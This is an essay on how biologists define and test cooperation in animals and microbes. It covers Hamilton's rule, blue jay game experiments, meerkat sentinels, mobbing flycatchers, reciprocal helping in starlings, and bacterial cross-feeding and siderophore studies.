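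Even on Wilson's account, the helper is not a cooperator under the selection definition. If the partner's share again vanishes, every helper leaves 11 offspring and everyone else leaves 10, so helpers rise from 50 per cent to 52.4 per cent in one generation, slightly faster than before. The partner's gain therefore does not help the behaviour spread, whether biologists count by individuals or by groups.

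The answer changes if the partners are full siblings. The helper still gains 1 directly, and the sibling's gain of 3 adds an indirect benefit of 1.5. The direct gain alone would be enough for selection to favour helping, but the indirect benefit makes that selection more than twice as strong. This is the overdetermined case again, and the two tests disagree about it.

Group size also matters. If the same benefit of 6 is shared among four individuals, each gets 1.5, and a helper that gives up 2 has a net loss of 0.5. By Hamilton's rule, helping can then spread only if the helper's relatedness to the other three, who gain 4.5 in total, is more than one ninth. Helping is then altruism, and therefore cooperation under the selection definition, although the helper does the same thing as it did in a pair.

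Competition between groups can have a similar effect among unrelated individuals. West and colleagues give a formula for such a case, in which the group with more resources reproduces more successfully. Suppose each of four members has 1 unit of resources, and one of them puts its unit into a shared pot, where it triples. Each member gets 0.75 from the pot. The helper ends up with 0.75 and the others with 1.75 each, so the group has 6 units. A rival group without helpers has 4. If the poorer group reproduces 40 per cent as well as the richer one, and members reproduce in proportion to their share of their group's resources, the helper's fitness is 0.125, compared with 0.1 for a member of the rival group.

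The helper's own share of the pot is smaller than its cost of helping here. It benefits because the others' gains help its group win. If the other three got nothing from the pot, the group would have only 3.75 units and would lose to the rival group. The helper's fitness would fall to 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a member of the rival group. The others' gain is therefore part of why selection favours helping, so this helper cooperates under the selection definition even though it is helping strangers.

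## Animals that hunt, keep watch and mob predators together

Biologists can remove the other animals' gain from a calculation to see whether helping would still spread, but they can seldom do this with real animals. They can measure what an animal gains by helping now, or change what its partner does and see how the animal responds, but they then have to infer what selection favoured in the past.

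### Blue jays that play for food

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs. In 1995 Clements and Stephens published an experiment in which captive blue jays played two games for food. Stevens and Stephens (2004) report in *The economic basis of cooperation* that the birds readily cooperated in a game that gave them no temptation to cheat, but not in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a bird gets more food in each round by not cooperating ("defecting").

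Clements and Stephens defined cooperation as "joint action for mutual benefit". This is an outcome definition, and the jays met it in the game without temptation. Mutual benefit isn't enough to meet the selection definition, since a bird may choose a perch just because it gets more food there.

Stevens and Stephens tested four pairs of jays on a new apparatus. Each bird chose between two perches, and its choice sent food pellets to that bird, to its partner or into a bin that neither could reach.

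| Game | Choosing "cooperate" | Choosing "defect" | Trials in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only | 3 pellets to itself | Nothing to either | At least 75% (training target) |
| Defect only | 2 to its partner | 2 to itself | 6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 to its partner | 2 to itself | 5% |
| Opponent control | 3 to its partner | Nothing to either | 54% |

The birds played the cooperate-only game until they reached the target three days in a row, then switched to one of the other games for about 11 days. The last three percentages come from the final third of those trials. Two birds choosing at random would both cooperate 25 per cent of the time. Cooperation almost vanished in games where a bird got food by defecting, even though two cooperating birds in the prisoner's dilemma would have had 3 pellets each instead of 2. It lasted better when a bird could feed its partner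 without giving up any food, though four pairs is a small sample.

In the opponent-control game, a bird eats only if its partner feeds it, so two cooperating birds benefit each other. In the cooperate-only game, each bird feeds only itself, and the pair are just eating side by side. Stevens and Stephens count this as cooperation too, but an outcome definition that requires the partners to gain from their interaction would exclude it.

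In an earlier experiment, reported in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) found a way to keep jays cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. They used eight pairs, in which one bird chose freely and the apparatus made the other follow a rule. The partner either always defected or played tit for tat, copying the free bird's previous choice. The free bird got 4 pellets if both cooperated, 6 if only it defected, 2 if both defected and none if only it cooperated.

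A bird that keeps cooperating with a partner that copies its moves gets 16 pellets in four rounds. A bird that switches to defecting gets 6 in the first round but only 2 in each of the next three, for a total of 12. Defecting yields more food at first, and animals often value food much less if they have to wait even a second for it. In some trials, the researchers therefore held the pellets in a transparent box that opened after every fourth round. Cooperation stayed high over 1,000 trials when the partner played tit for tat and the food came in batches. It declined in the other three combinations of partner strategy and food timing, although three of the eight birds kept cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner even when food came after every round.

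The jays had learned to respond to a partner that reciprocated. But the partner received two pellets a round whatever the free bird did, so the free bird's choice of the "cooperation" perch did not provide food for any other bird. Neither definition would count that choice as cooperation.

Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, objects that such experiments leave out natural and social cues that might trigger reciprocity in the wild. The jays' failures are therefore weak evidence that wild animals seldom reciprocate. Field studies include those cues, but as Stephens and colleagues point out, researchers usually can't confirm that wild animals face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

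### Lions that hunt and fish that inspect predators

Scheel and Packer (1991) studied what individual lions did during group hunts in the Serengeti to find out whether they hunted together or just side by side. Lions tended to hunt together when the prey was hard to catch, such as buffalo or zebra. When the prey was easier to catch, such as warthog, they often left the hunting to a companion.

Self-interest could produce this pattern. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of two lions gets meat worth 10 from a kill, even if only one hunts, and that a lion loses 1 by joining the chase. If one hunter catches a warthog half the time and two catch it 58 per cent of the time, the second lion gains 0.8 on average by joining but loses 1, so it does better to watch. If a second hunter raises the chance of killing a buffalo from 10 to 40 per cent, the second lion gains 3 on average and still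 loses only 1, so it does better to join. The first lion also gains 3, but the second would have joined even if the first gained nothing.

Under the broadest outcome definition, even the lone warthog hunter is cooperating with the lions that watch and then eat. Dugatkin's definition, which requires collective action, covers the buffalo hunt but not the warthog hunt. For the selection definition, comparing related and unrelated lions could provide evidence that the companion's meal mattered. If the two lions are full sisters, the sister's extra 0.8 from the warthog hunt counts as another 0.4 for the joiner, which brings her total to 1.2 and makes joining worthwhile. Sisters should therefore join some hunts that unrelated lions would leave to each other. Testing this would require a good estimate of how much a lion loses by chasing prey, which is hard to get.

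Lions also defend territory together, and Carter uses this example to question whether classifying such cases helps biologists much. Male lions can lose all their offspring if a foreign male takes over, so a male might do best to confront an intruder even if nobody follows. A female is likely to lose only some of her young, so she might do better to hang back if the others do. Carter asks whether the males are practising pseudo-reciprocity and the females reciprocity in the same defence. The answer at least affects what we should expect the lions to do, because a male that would defend alone gives his companions a by-product benefit and should keep defending when they stop.

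Some small fish approach a predator in pairs, apparently to find out how dangerous it is. In 1987 Manfred Milinski argued that each fish goes closer only if its partner keeps up, which would be reciprocity. Critics answered that two fish would look just as coordinated if each was drawn to both the predator and the other fish. Carter reports that in later studies, inspection depended on a predator actually being present, and fish preferred particular partners. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' account. But a fish could also prefer a bold partner because the partner's boldness makes its own trip safer, and the partner might then be bold for its own reasons.

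### Meerkats on guard

Meerkats are small mongooses that dig for much of their food and can't see predators while digging. Short (2021) explains in *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats* that a foraging group has a sentinel on a raised spot about half the time. While on duty, the sentinel calls continuously and gives the alarm if it sees a predator, and the others look up less often. Biologists used to explain sentinel duty as help for relatives or as a favour that others would return.

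Clutton-Brock, O'Riain and colleagues (1999), in *Selfish sentinels in cooperative mammals*, supported a simpler explanation, that once a meerkat has a full stomach, keeping watch may be the best thing it can do for itself if no other meerkat is already doing so. The researchers fed ten meerkats 25 grams of hard-boiled egg and compared their guarding with their guarding on five earlier days without egg. In six groups, they also fed some helpers every day for 30 days and left others unfed. Extra food increased guarding. Sentinels chose safe places, and in more than 2,000 hours of observation no predator attacked a sentinel. Meerkats seldom did two turns in a row but had no regular rota. Solitary meerkats spent as much time on guard as those in groups.

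If this explanation is complete, the group's safety is a by-product benefit, so the sentinel cooperates under an outcome definition but not under the selection definition.

The egg experiments don't test that last step very well, because a well-fed animal has more time to guard, whether for itself or for others. The solitary meerkats are better evidence, as are birds called Arabian babblers. *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters* describes birds that had left their groups and lived alone. All of them still acted as sentinels, and they gave alarm calls as often as they had in their groups, perhaps to let predators know that they had been seen. The paper concludes that a lone bird's guarding can benefit only that bird.

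That conclusion goes a little too far. Lone sentinels make it likely that guarding has some private benefit, but they don't make it likely that the group's benefit never mattered. A lone bird or meerkat inherited its habits from ancestors that lived in groups. If selection raised the amount of guarding because companions benefited, an animal that can't adjust this amount would guard just as much after its companions had gone. Similarly, the digger in the earlier model might keep making an oversized burrow after its neighbour left.

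Santema and Clutton-Brock (2013), in *Meerkat helpers increase sentinel behaviour and bipedal vigilance*, framed the question in terms of the selection definition, asking whether the group's safety is "an unselected by-product" of guarding or one of the forces that favour it. They watched non-breeding helpers just before and just after the dominant female's pups began to join foraging trips. Helpers of both sexes were more likely to act as sentinels once the pups had joined. Females also stood on their hind legs to look around more often and found less food.

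The researchers concluded that guarding is a form of cooperation. In the University of Cambridge's *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic*, Santema says that protecting others is "another motivation" besides the guard's own safety. The definition of cooperation depends on why a behaviour was selected rather than on the animal's motive, but the result is also relevant to selection. The meerkats watched more when others had more to gain, as the earlier model predicts if part of that gain returns to the actor or goes to its relatives. However, pups might attract predators and so endanger the adults, in which case the adults could be guarding more for their own safety. Researchers could test this by playing recordings of begging pups where there are none to protect and seeing whether adults guard more.

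Together with the 1999 study, the result suggests that meerkats guard partly for themselves and do some extra guarding for the young. The extra guarding would be cooperation under the selection definition. How much of the rest also counts depends on how "at least partially" is read. Guarding may have other private benefits too. For example, *Sexually selected sentinels* considers whether a sentinel is also looking out for rivals of its own sex.

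A recent model shows why taking turns on watch isn't good evidence of cooperation. Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026), in *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, assume that everyone benefits equally from the group's total watchfulness, while each animal bears the burden of its own share. If an animal has to climb a mound to see anything, most of the effort is in getting there, so it may as well watch carefully once it is up. One animal then does nearly all the watching. In open country, where each further minute of watching is a greater burden than the last, everyone does a little. Both patterns appear whether the animals maximise their own fitness or the group's average. Sentinels also take turns in both cases, because a hungry one goes off to feed and a better-fed one replaces it.

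The two kinds of group should differ in how much they watch. In one version of the model, the chance that a predator gets close unseen is e^−S, complete safety is worth r to each animal, and each unit of watching costs 1. A selfish animal keeps adding to its watching until the next bit is worth no more to it than it costs:

re^−S = 1

In a cooperative group of N animals, the same bit of watching counts N times, because everyone benefits:

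Nre^−S = 1

If r is 5 and there are 16 animals, one predator in 5 gets past the selfish group but only one in 80 gets past the cooperative one. To use this difference, a biologist would have to know what an animal gives up by keeping watch. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest measuring how much food animals find at different levels of vigilance, or adding and removing lookout points.

### Flycatchers that mob owls

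Small birds often mob a predator, which means they gather round it, calling and harassing it until it leaves. Pied flycatchers sometimes join in at a neighbour's nest. This is risky because, according to one of the papers in a thesis by Krama (2007), long mobbing makes a predator more likely to raid the nest.

In 2008 Indrikis Krams and colleagues reported an experiment on 44 trios of breeding pairs, whose nest boxes stood about 50 metres apart. They put a stuffed owl at the nest of pair A and caged pair B so that it couldn't help. Pair C joined A in mobbing the owl. An hour later, the researchers put owls at the nests of B and C at the same time, and A went to C in 30 of 32 trials. They then put an owl only at B's nest. In 8 of 9 trials C helped B, but A did not.

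Krams and colleagues saw this as reciprocity, with A helping C because C had helped A, and refusing B because B had not. Russell and Wright disagreed. An owl hunts over an area much larger than a flycatcher's territory, so C had its own reason to drive the owl away from A's nest. A then knew that C was willing to mob, and mobbing together is safer and more effective than mobbing alone. On this account, A went to C because C was the better partner, and stayed away from B because A expected to face the owl alone. The birds did not need to keep track of favours, and any benefit to the neighbours was a by-product.

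Wheatcroft and Krams accepted that this could explain the first two stages, but pointed out that the B pairs always mobbed owls at their own nests. A could hear or see that B was already mobbing, so it had no reason to guess from past experience whether it would be alone. This is a strong reply, although Russell and Wright could still say that a pair with a bad record might give up halfway through. That would make their explanation less simple than it first looked. Connor suggested instead that A was keeping away from possible parasites at B's nest.

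In one of two later experiments that Carter describes, the researchers varied the distance between nests. At 20 to 24 metres, pairs always helped their neighbours, whether or not those neighbours had helped them before. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped them. Carter's explanation is that mobbing a predator so close benefits the helpers themselves, while helping further away benefits them only if the neighbours later help in return.

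In the other experiment, the researchers removed pair B but sometimes played recordings of its alarm calls, so that it seemed to be at home and unwilling to help. Pair A later helped B in only 2 of 20 cases after these recordings, but in 20 of 21 after B had seemed to be away. Pair A could have been forgiving neighbours that had an excuse, but Russell and Wright's account predicts much the same result, because B showed itself to be a poor partner only when it seemed to stay at home during an attack.

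The distance experiment is more helpful for deciding what to call cooperation. An outcome definition counts the help as cooperation at every distance, because the neighbour always benefits. The selection definition probably excludes help between close nests, unless the neighbour's gain also added to selection for it. It includes help between distant nests if that help evolved because neighbours return it. Under the selection definition, the same bird mobbing the same kind of owl could therefore be cooperating at 80 metres but not at 20, which matches a real difference in when the bird is willing to help.

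### Starlings that swap roles

Superb starlings live in groups of 7 to 60 birds. Up to 16 helpers feed a breeding pair's chicks and defend the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* covers nine groups in Kenya during 40 breeding seasons over 20 years. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 visits by 563 helpers to 410 nests.

Helpers favoured relatives, giving 76 per cent more help at a relatedness of 0.19 than at 0. But birds that had stayed in the group where they hatched gave more than half of their help to non-relatives, so kinship alone can't explain why they helped.

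Most of the birds with complete life records switched between breeding and helping more than once, so a breeder could later help its former helper. The researchers saw this happen in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have seen it. The average gap between help given and help received was 272 days. After allowing for kinship, birds helped about 2.7 times as much in reciprocating pairs as in others.

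Reciprocity would explain this well, but pseudo-reciprocity might too. A helper might benefit later from a mate, a breeding position or food that became available because it had helped. It might also benefit from living in a larger group, where adults survive better. According to the paper, pseudo-reciprocity is hard to reject because biologists can think of so many such by-products. But group size can't explain everything, because any new member makes a group larger, yet the starlings preferred to help particular non-relatives.

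Another reason for caution is that the researchers counted a pair as reciprocating if help had gone the other way at any time in the study, even later. The result shows that some birds help each other, but not that one bird helps because the other did. The researchers checked that kinship, distance and total help from the group didn't account for the pattern, but two birds might still get on well for some other reason and help each other whenever they can.

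In an experiment on dwarf mongooses, researchers played sounds that made particular animals seem to keep watch more than they did, and the others groomed those animals more later that day. The same approach might work with starlings, which recognise one another's calls, but the experiment would have to last most of a year because starlings take that long to return help.

The starling study also shows how easily reciprocity can be missed. The bias towards relatives was clear after three breeding seasons, but reciprocity took at least 27 to detect, so even ten years of data on these birds would have been too little. Biologists who find no reciprocity in a few seasons have little reason to conclude that help is a by-product.

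Helping benefits the chicks and their parents, and it meets the selection definition of cooperation whether it evolved through kinship, reciprocity or pseudo-reciprocity. A male that feeds chicks only because being at the nest gives him a chance to mate would be an exception. Helpers father fewer than 7 per cent of the young, so the chance to mate probably explains only a small part of the help.

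### From present behaviour to past selection

None of these studies compared the offspring of animals that had inherited different tendencies to help, which would be the most direct evidence of selection. They show what animals gain now, or how they respond to their partners. When an animal helps only useful partners, this suggests that selection favoured helping because of the benefits the helper gets in return, but there could be another explanation.

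The blue jays adjusted their choices to a tit-for-tat partner in a game that no wild jay has played. Selection could have prepared them for it only by making them good at learning where food comes from. Flycatchers could likewise learn which neighbours are worth helping. The starling paper uses this point to defend reciprocity, because it means that animals don't need to be clever to reciprocate. But if a general ability to learn is enough to produce reciprocity, then finding reciprocity doesn't show that selection favoured helping as such. Researchers would also need to know whether birds that help in this way raise more young because their neighbours return the help.

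Biologists can look for evidence of past selection by comparing populations. Carter cites a study which found that guppies from places with many predators inspect them differently from guppies from places with few, which suggests that selection has shaped the behaviour. But inspecting a predator protects both the guppy and its companion, and both benefits probably change with the number of predators. To separate the two benefits, researchers would need populations that face the same danger but whose companions benefit by different amounts, and such populations are rare.

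## Microbes that live on each other's products

Researchers can set up this kind of comparison much more easily with bacteria than with guppies. They can grow one strain with or without a partner, control whether the strain benefits in turn from the partner's gain, and see what evolves over a few hundred generations. Bacteria also routinely use one another's products, which biologists call cross-feeding. In the human gut, for example, only 40 to 65 per cent of microbial species make B vitamins, and the rest rely on vitamins that other species make (Hesse and O'Brien, 2024, *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*).

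### How a leak creates dependence

A cell often makes more of some substance than it can use, and the surplus can poison it. Many bacteria can't break the surplus down, so it leaks out or they pump it out. Cells that burst also spill their contents. Stress can make membranes leakier, so Hesse and O'Brien expect more cross-feeding in harsh conditions. This explanation links hardship to mutual benefit more simply than the common-enemy hypothesis does, because it doesn't require any cell to gain from joint action.

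Suppose the surplus is an amino acid that a neighbour also spends energy making. If a mutation disables one of the genes involved, the neighbour saves that energy and takes the amino acid from its surroundings. Its descendants may outgrow the cells that still make their own, but they can no longer live without a supplier.

The Black Queen hypothesis extends this reasoning to any "leaky" function, meaning one where the organism performing it can't keep all the benefit to itself. The name refers to the queen of spades, which players try to avoid in the card game hearts. *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* explains that some lineages can save resources by losing a leaky function and relying on others that keep it. This reliance requires neither kinship nor reciprocity.

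The original case was *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium that is extremely abundant in the open ocean. Hydrogen peroxide harms it, yet it has lost catalase, an enzyme that destroys the peroxide. Other microbes remove the peroxide to protect themselves, which also makes the surrounding water safer. *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth* describes an apparent paradox. One early branch of *Prochlorococcus* is too sensitive to strong light to live near the surface, where there is more peroxide, but it resists peroxide better than the types that thrive there. This makes sense if the surface types could survive losing their defences because their neighbours were already removing the peroxide.

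Those neighbours probably included other phytoplankton that compete with *Prochlorococcus*, according to *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*. Selection is unlikely to have favoured removing peroxide to help a rival, so this protection looks like a pure by-product benefit.

A microbe benefits from losing a leaky function only while enough of its neighbours keep it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a helper makes an enzyme that destroys a toxin inside its own cell. Making the enzyme reduces the helper's growth rate by 0.05, so it always grows at a rate of 0.95. A mutant without the enzyme grows at a rate equal to five times the helpers' share of the population, up to a maximum of 1.

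| Share of helpers | Growth of a helper | Growth of a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 19% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nearly 0% | 0.95 | Nearly 0 |

Mutants that lack the enzyme spread until helpers make up 19 per cent of the population. Below that share, a cell does better with its own enzyme, so some helpers always remain. They persist because the enzyme benefits them, not because it protects the mutants. Without that protection, the mutants would die out and every cell would be a helper, so the benefit to others makes helping rarer.

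Which of two strains ends up protecting the other can depend on which one needs the protection more. Hesse and O'Brien describe an experiment by Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues with two strains of *Escherichia coli*, one living on the sugar mannose and the other on galactose. Both carried genes for an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ampicillin outside the cell. In 15 of 18 populations, the galactose strain became susceptible to ampicillin and relied on the mannose strain for protection. The mannose strain had less natural resistance, so it needed the enzyme more.

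Dependence doesn't evolve everywhere. Hesse and O'Brien cite an experiment in which *E. coli* lost the ability to make some amino acids in fewer than 2,000 generations, but the environment already contained amino acids. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* used single-cell imaging and a mathematical model to study such mutants early on. Normal *E. coli* cells leaked so few amino acids that mutants among them grew poorly, and mutants that clustered together used up the small supply. The mutants gained an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

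### The "illusion of cooperation"

Microbiologists often call an interaction cooperative when one species helps another to grow. Hesse and O'Brien think this label creates an unnecessary puzzle, because it leads people to ask why a bacterium would use its resources to help an unrelated species. Such help lasts only if the helper gets something back, so a biologist who starts from the label will look for a return. But if the helper is just leaking a product, there may be no return to find, and the helper is merely the one that kept the function when its neighbours lost it.

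Hesse and O'Brien adopt West and colleagues' definition of cooperation, and part of their conclusion follows from that definition. Someone who defines cooperation by its outcome could agree with them about leaks and still call the result cooperation. They also claim that gene loss is enough to create communities whose members need one another. This is a factual claim that doesn't depend on the definition, and the ampicillin experiment supports it.

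It is less certain how many natural dependencies began this way. Hesse and O'Brien acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from genome sequences, which often can't show whether a species lost an ability or gained a new way to use its neighbours' products. The difference matters because a species that has lost a gene usually still competes with its helper for the same food, whereas one that has evolved to eat its helper's waste competes with it less.

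Their argument also shows that a single molecule can count as both cooperation and a by-product. Siderophores, which scavenge iron, probably count as cooperation within a species, because the benefit to genetically identical neighbours helps maintain siderophore production. Another species that uses the same siderophores gets a by-product benefit. Whether making siderophores is cooperation therefore depends on who the recipient is.

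### Growing producers apart and together

West and Griffin describe a standard way to test whether a bacterial trait is cooperative. A researcher takes two strains that are genetically identical except that one makes a public good and the other doesn't, and grows them separately and together. If the product is a cooperative public good, the producers should grow better than the non-producers when each strain is alone, because they benefit from one another's output. In a mixture, the non-producers should outgrow the producers, because they use the product without spending resources to make it. The mixture should grow more slowly than the producers do alone. Experiments on siderophores and several enzymes have found this pattern in a range of species.

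Many by-products don't fit this pattern. If a cell has to get rid of its waste to stay healthy, a mutant that keeps its waste should do badly even in a mixture. The two waste-eating bacteria would therefore fail the test.

But the helpers in the table above would show most of the pattern, although they make the enzyme only to protect themselves. Alone, they grow at 0.95 while the mutants die. In an equal mixture, the mutants grow faster than the helpers, at 1. The only mismatch is that the mixture averages 0.975, slightly faster than the helpers alone, when the pattern requires it to grow more slowly. A newly engineered strain that releases a costly nutrient could show the whole pattern, even though it had never been selected to feed its neighbours. So the pattern shows that others can exploit a costly product, but not why producers make it.

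Varying the proportions of producers and mutants would help show whether producers benefit privately from what they make. The helpers in the table do better than mutants when helpers make up less than 19 per cent of the population, and this private benefit is why they persist. If producers do worse at every proportion, their persistence needs some other explanation.

Experiments that vary relatedness provide better evidence. Researchers start with a mixture of producers and non-producers, then keep some populations at high relatedness, for example by founding each new culture from very few cells, and others at low relatedness, by founding cultures from many cells or by mixing them. West and Griffin report that producers consistently take over at high relatedness and disappear at low relatedness. In one such experiment, in mice infected with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which of two strains won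 also depended on relatedness.

The most informative part of this result is that the producers disappear. In the invented example, helpers in a well-mixed population would level off at 19 per cent, because their private benefit protects them when they are rare. If producers vanish altogether, their private benefit isn't enough to maintain the trait under those conditions. They persist when their neighbours are clones, so the benefit to those neighbours must be part of the reason. The trait therefore meets the selection definition, at least in the laboratory.

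For wild bacteria, West and Griffin rely partly on comparisons between species. Species that always form groups of clones are more likely to have sterile helper cells than species whose groups form when separate cells come together. They also cite the studies that found extra variation in the cooperative genes of *P. aeruginosa* and *Bacillus subtilis*. These studies suggest an average relatedness between cells of about 0.8. Under Hamilton's rule, selection at that level favours help when the recipients gain more than 1.25 times what the actor loses.

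One version of the genetic comparison addresses the earlier problem that genes may vary more simply because cells use them only in some conditions. Many bacteria use quorum sensing, in which they detect crowding through molecules they release and turn on certain genes in response. These include genes for both private traits and public goods, so researchers can compare the two kinds when cells switch them on in the same way. The genes for public goods still varied more in both species, which strengthens the case that selection acted on them partly through neighbours.

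### The dispute over iron-scavenging molecules

Pyoverdin, a siderophore that *Pseudomonas* bacteria release, became a standard example of a bacterial public good. In 2013 Xue-Xian Zhang and Paul Rainey questioned whether making it was generally a social trait. They measured how well mutants that had stopped making pyoverdin grew in different conditions. Mutants could gain an advantage simply because they no longer made a molecule they didn't need, and in some conditions only the producers seemed to benefit from it. Pyoverdin production ranged from social to asocial, depending on the environment.

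Rolf Kümmerli and Adin Ross-Gillespie replied that social evolution theory predicts such variation, because the costs and benefits of a siderophore change with the environment. West and Griffin make a related point about experimental design, comparing the study of siderophores where iron is plentiful to the study of cooperative hunting in zoo dogs that have all the food they want.

The reply is right about the theory, but it makes the claim that siderophores are cooperative harder to refute. If biologists can attribute any unfavourable result to testing in the wrong environment, they need independent evidence about which environments matter.

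In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, *P. aeruginosa* often stops making siderophores over time. West and Griffin say this is because cheats take over, but they also consider the alternative that the bacteria no longer need to scavenge iron. However, the mutants keep the ability to take up siderophores until every other strain has stopped producing them. The bacteria then make more use of another system, which takes iron from haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin. This system seems less efficient, but neighbours can't exploit it. Cells that didn't need iron would have little reason to switch to it.

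*No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation* reports less favourable evidence from an experiment with siderophore producers in a complex community of bacteria. Relatedness within the species made no difference to cooperation. Non-producers did relatively better in the presence of the community, but still had no advantage over producers. The paper therefore suggests that functions such as siderophore production might disappear by chance rather than through selection.

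It seems reasonable to call siderophore production cooperation where relatedness experiments or histories like the one in the lung support it, but not to assume that all siderophore production in soil is cooperation. Zhang and Rainey were right to object to that assumption, even if their results don't count against social evolution theory.

### How waste disposal can become costly help

Hesse and O'Brien describe how Black Queen dependence could turn into cooperation. Strains A and B each make two useful products that leak. B loses the ability to make one and comes to depend on A for it, then A loses the ability to make the other and comes to depend on B. At this point each strain still makes its remaining product for its own use. Finally, selection favours greater output by each strain because a better-fed partner gives more back. Hesse and O'Brien count only this last stage as cooperation.

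Their standard may be stricter than West and colleagues' definition, under which A's leak could count as cooperation even if the benefit to B only maintained the leak at its old level. But an increase in the leak is easier to detect, and researchers have looked for that in experiments.

Harcombe (2010), in *Novel cooperation experimentally evolved between species*, paired *Salmonella enterica* with a strain of *E. coli* that couldn't make methionine, an amino acid it needed. The bacteria were fed lactose, which only the *E. coli* could digest. *Salmonella* ate the waste that *E. coli* released, and evolved to release methionine, although this reduced its own fitness.

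The return depended on cells staying close to where they grew, as they do on a solid surface. A *Salmonella* cell that releases methionine feeds the *E. coli* around it, which then release more food near that cell and its descendants. In a shaken flask, all the *Salmonella* cells would share the extra food equally. Harcombe found that the new cooperation disappeared if he either removed the spatial structure or stopped *Salmonella* from consuming waste.

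This is close to a direct test of the selection definition. In the burrow model, either change cuts the share of the partner's gain that comes back to the actor, *k*, to roughly zero. If *Salmonella* had released methionine for a reason unrelated to its partner's gain, neither change should have mattered much.

Douglas, Chubiz and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel Mutations Result in a Wide Range of Cooperation and Community Consequences*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of releasing methionine in eight *Salmonella* strains that had evolved to do so. The amount released varied about a thousandfold, from 0.27 to 268 micromoles per litre at a standard cell density, whereas their ancestors released too little to detect. The two-species community took roughly 13 to 18 hours to double with the ancestors, but only about 2 to 3.3 hours with the evolved strains. The strains that supported the fastest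 community growth tended to grow slowest alone, which is good evidence that helping reduced the strains' own growth.

All eight strains had mutations in the same gene, *metA*, but their ancestors already had another change that helped methionine release evolve. Normal *Salmonella* has several controls that stop it from making too much methionine. *Identification of the potentiating mutations and synergistic epistasis* reports that direct selection on normal *Salmonella* produced a methionine releaser only once, and that this strain appeared slowly and helped little. Evolution went much faster when researchers first selected for resistance to ethionine, a toxic substance similar to methionine, which loosened one of the controls. The partner's benefit could then favour methionine release, which had become possible through a change selected for a different reason.

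In the original exchange, *Salmonella* gave help that lowered its own fitness, while *E. coli* gave only waste. Harcombe and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of bidirectional costly mutualism from byproduct consumption*, let the partners keep evolving on plates. In several communities, *E. coli* began to release the sugar galactose, which helped *Salmonella* grow but lowered the fitness of the *E. coli* that released it. *Lysis of Escherichia coli by colicin Ib contributes to bacterial cross-feeding* reports that this took 280 generations and that the cells, which had previously released less valuable substances such as acetate, had lost the function of a gene for using galactose.

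Other *E. coli* that grew more efficiently persisted alongside the galactose releasers, because releasing the sugar harmed the individual but benefited the group. The release arose through a loss of function, the same kind of mutation that creates dependence in the Black Queen hypothesis, so a broken gene is not a reliable sign that a cell's output is just a by-product.

*Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability* describes an experiment with two strains of *E. coli*, one unable to make tryptophan and the other unable to make tyrosine. When researchers grew the strains together, both evolved to produce more of the amino acid that the other needed. This didn't happen when they grew each strain alone and supplied the missing amino acid, which suggests that the increase wasn't just a side effect of adapting to the laboratory. *Differences in the fitness effects of traded resources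 shape traits and persistence* reports that yeast strains that exchange lysine and adenine also evolved to overproduce lysine more when they had no other supply, though adenine production changed only moderately.

These experiments show that by-products can develop into cooperation, but not that they usually do. *Data for limited partner feedback constrains the evolution of active mutualism* describes a community in which one strain supplies the amino acid tryptophan and gets another, proline, in return. Cells that released more tryptophan made their partners grow much faster, but the partners released only slightly more proline, so the overproducers were at a disadvantage. Being close to a partner wasn't enough to favor overproduction, because *k* was too small. The researchers suggest that this is why many natural exchanges are by-products or unavoidable leaks.

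One-way exchanges may even become more antagonistic. In *Unilateral cross-feeding constrains adaptive evolution, even in the producer*, the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* fed on products of *Acinetobacter johnsonii* and became more dependent on it over time. *A. johnsonii* evolved a slightly antagonistic response, which measurements of *P. putida*'s growth alone would not have revealed.

### How common bacterial cooperation is

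Estimates of how common cooperation is among bacteria depend heavily on the definition. In 2021 Jared Kehe and colleagues measured more than 180,000 interactions among 20 soil bacteria in 40 environments with different carbon sources. They found that positive effects on growth were common, but most occurred in pairs where one strain gained and the other lost. All of these positive effects count as cooperation under the broadest outcome definition, which requires only that the recipient gain, but most are excluded if both strains have to gain.

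Jacob Palmer and Kevin Foster emphasised this difference in 2022, when they argued that bacterial species rarely work together. Their view is compatible with Kehe and colleagues' results, because positive effects can be common even if mutual ones are rare.

Other experiments have found mutual gains more often. *Prevalent emergence of reciprocity among cross-feeding bacteria* paired four strains that couldn't make certain amino acids with 25 species that might supply them. In around 40 per cent of cases, both the recipient and the supplier grew significantly better together. Further tests showed that the suppliers' gains came from a general tendency of different species to benefit each other, not from the recipients' missing genes.

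Under an outcome definition that requires mutual gain, that 40 per cent counts as cooperation. Under the selection definition, it shows only that by-product mutualism is easy to find. The gains appeared as soon as the researchers put the strains together, so they can't have evolved because of those particular partners. Similar partners in the past might have shaped what each species releases, but the growth measurements don't show that.

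It is also unclear how well these figures represent natural communities. Hesse and O'Brien report estimates that up to 99.9 per cent of bacterial species won't grow in the laboratory by standard methods. Some of these species do grow when neighbours or their products are present, so dependence could be extremely common. But many others may fail to grow only because biologists haven't reproduced the right temperature, chemistry or other conditions.

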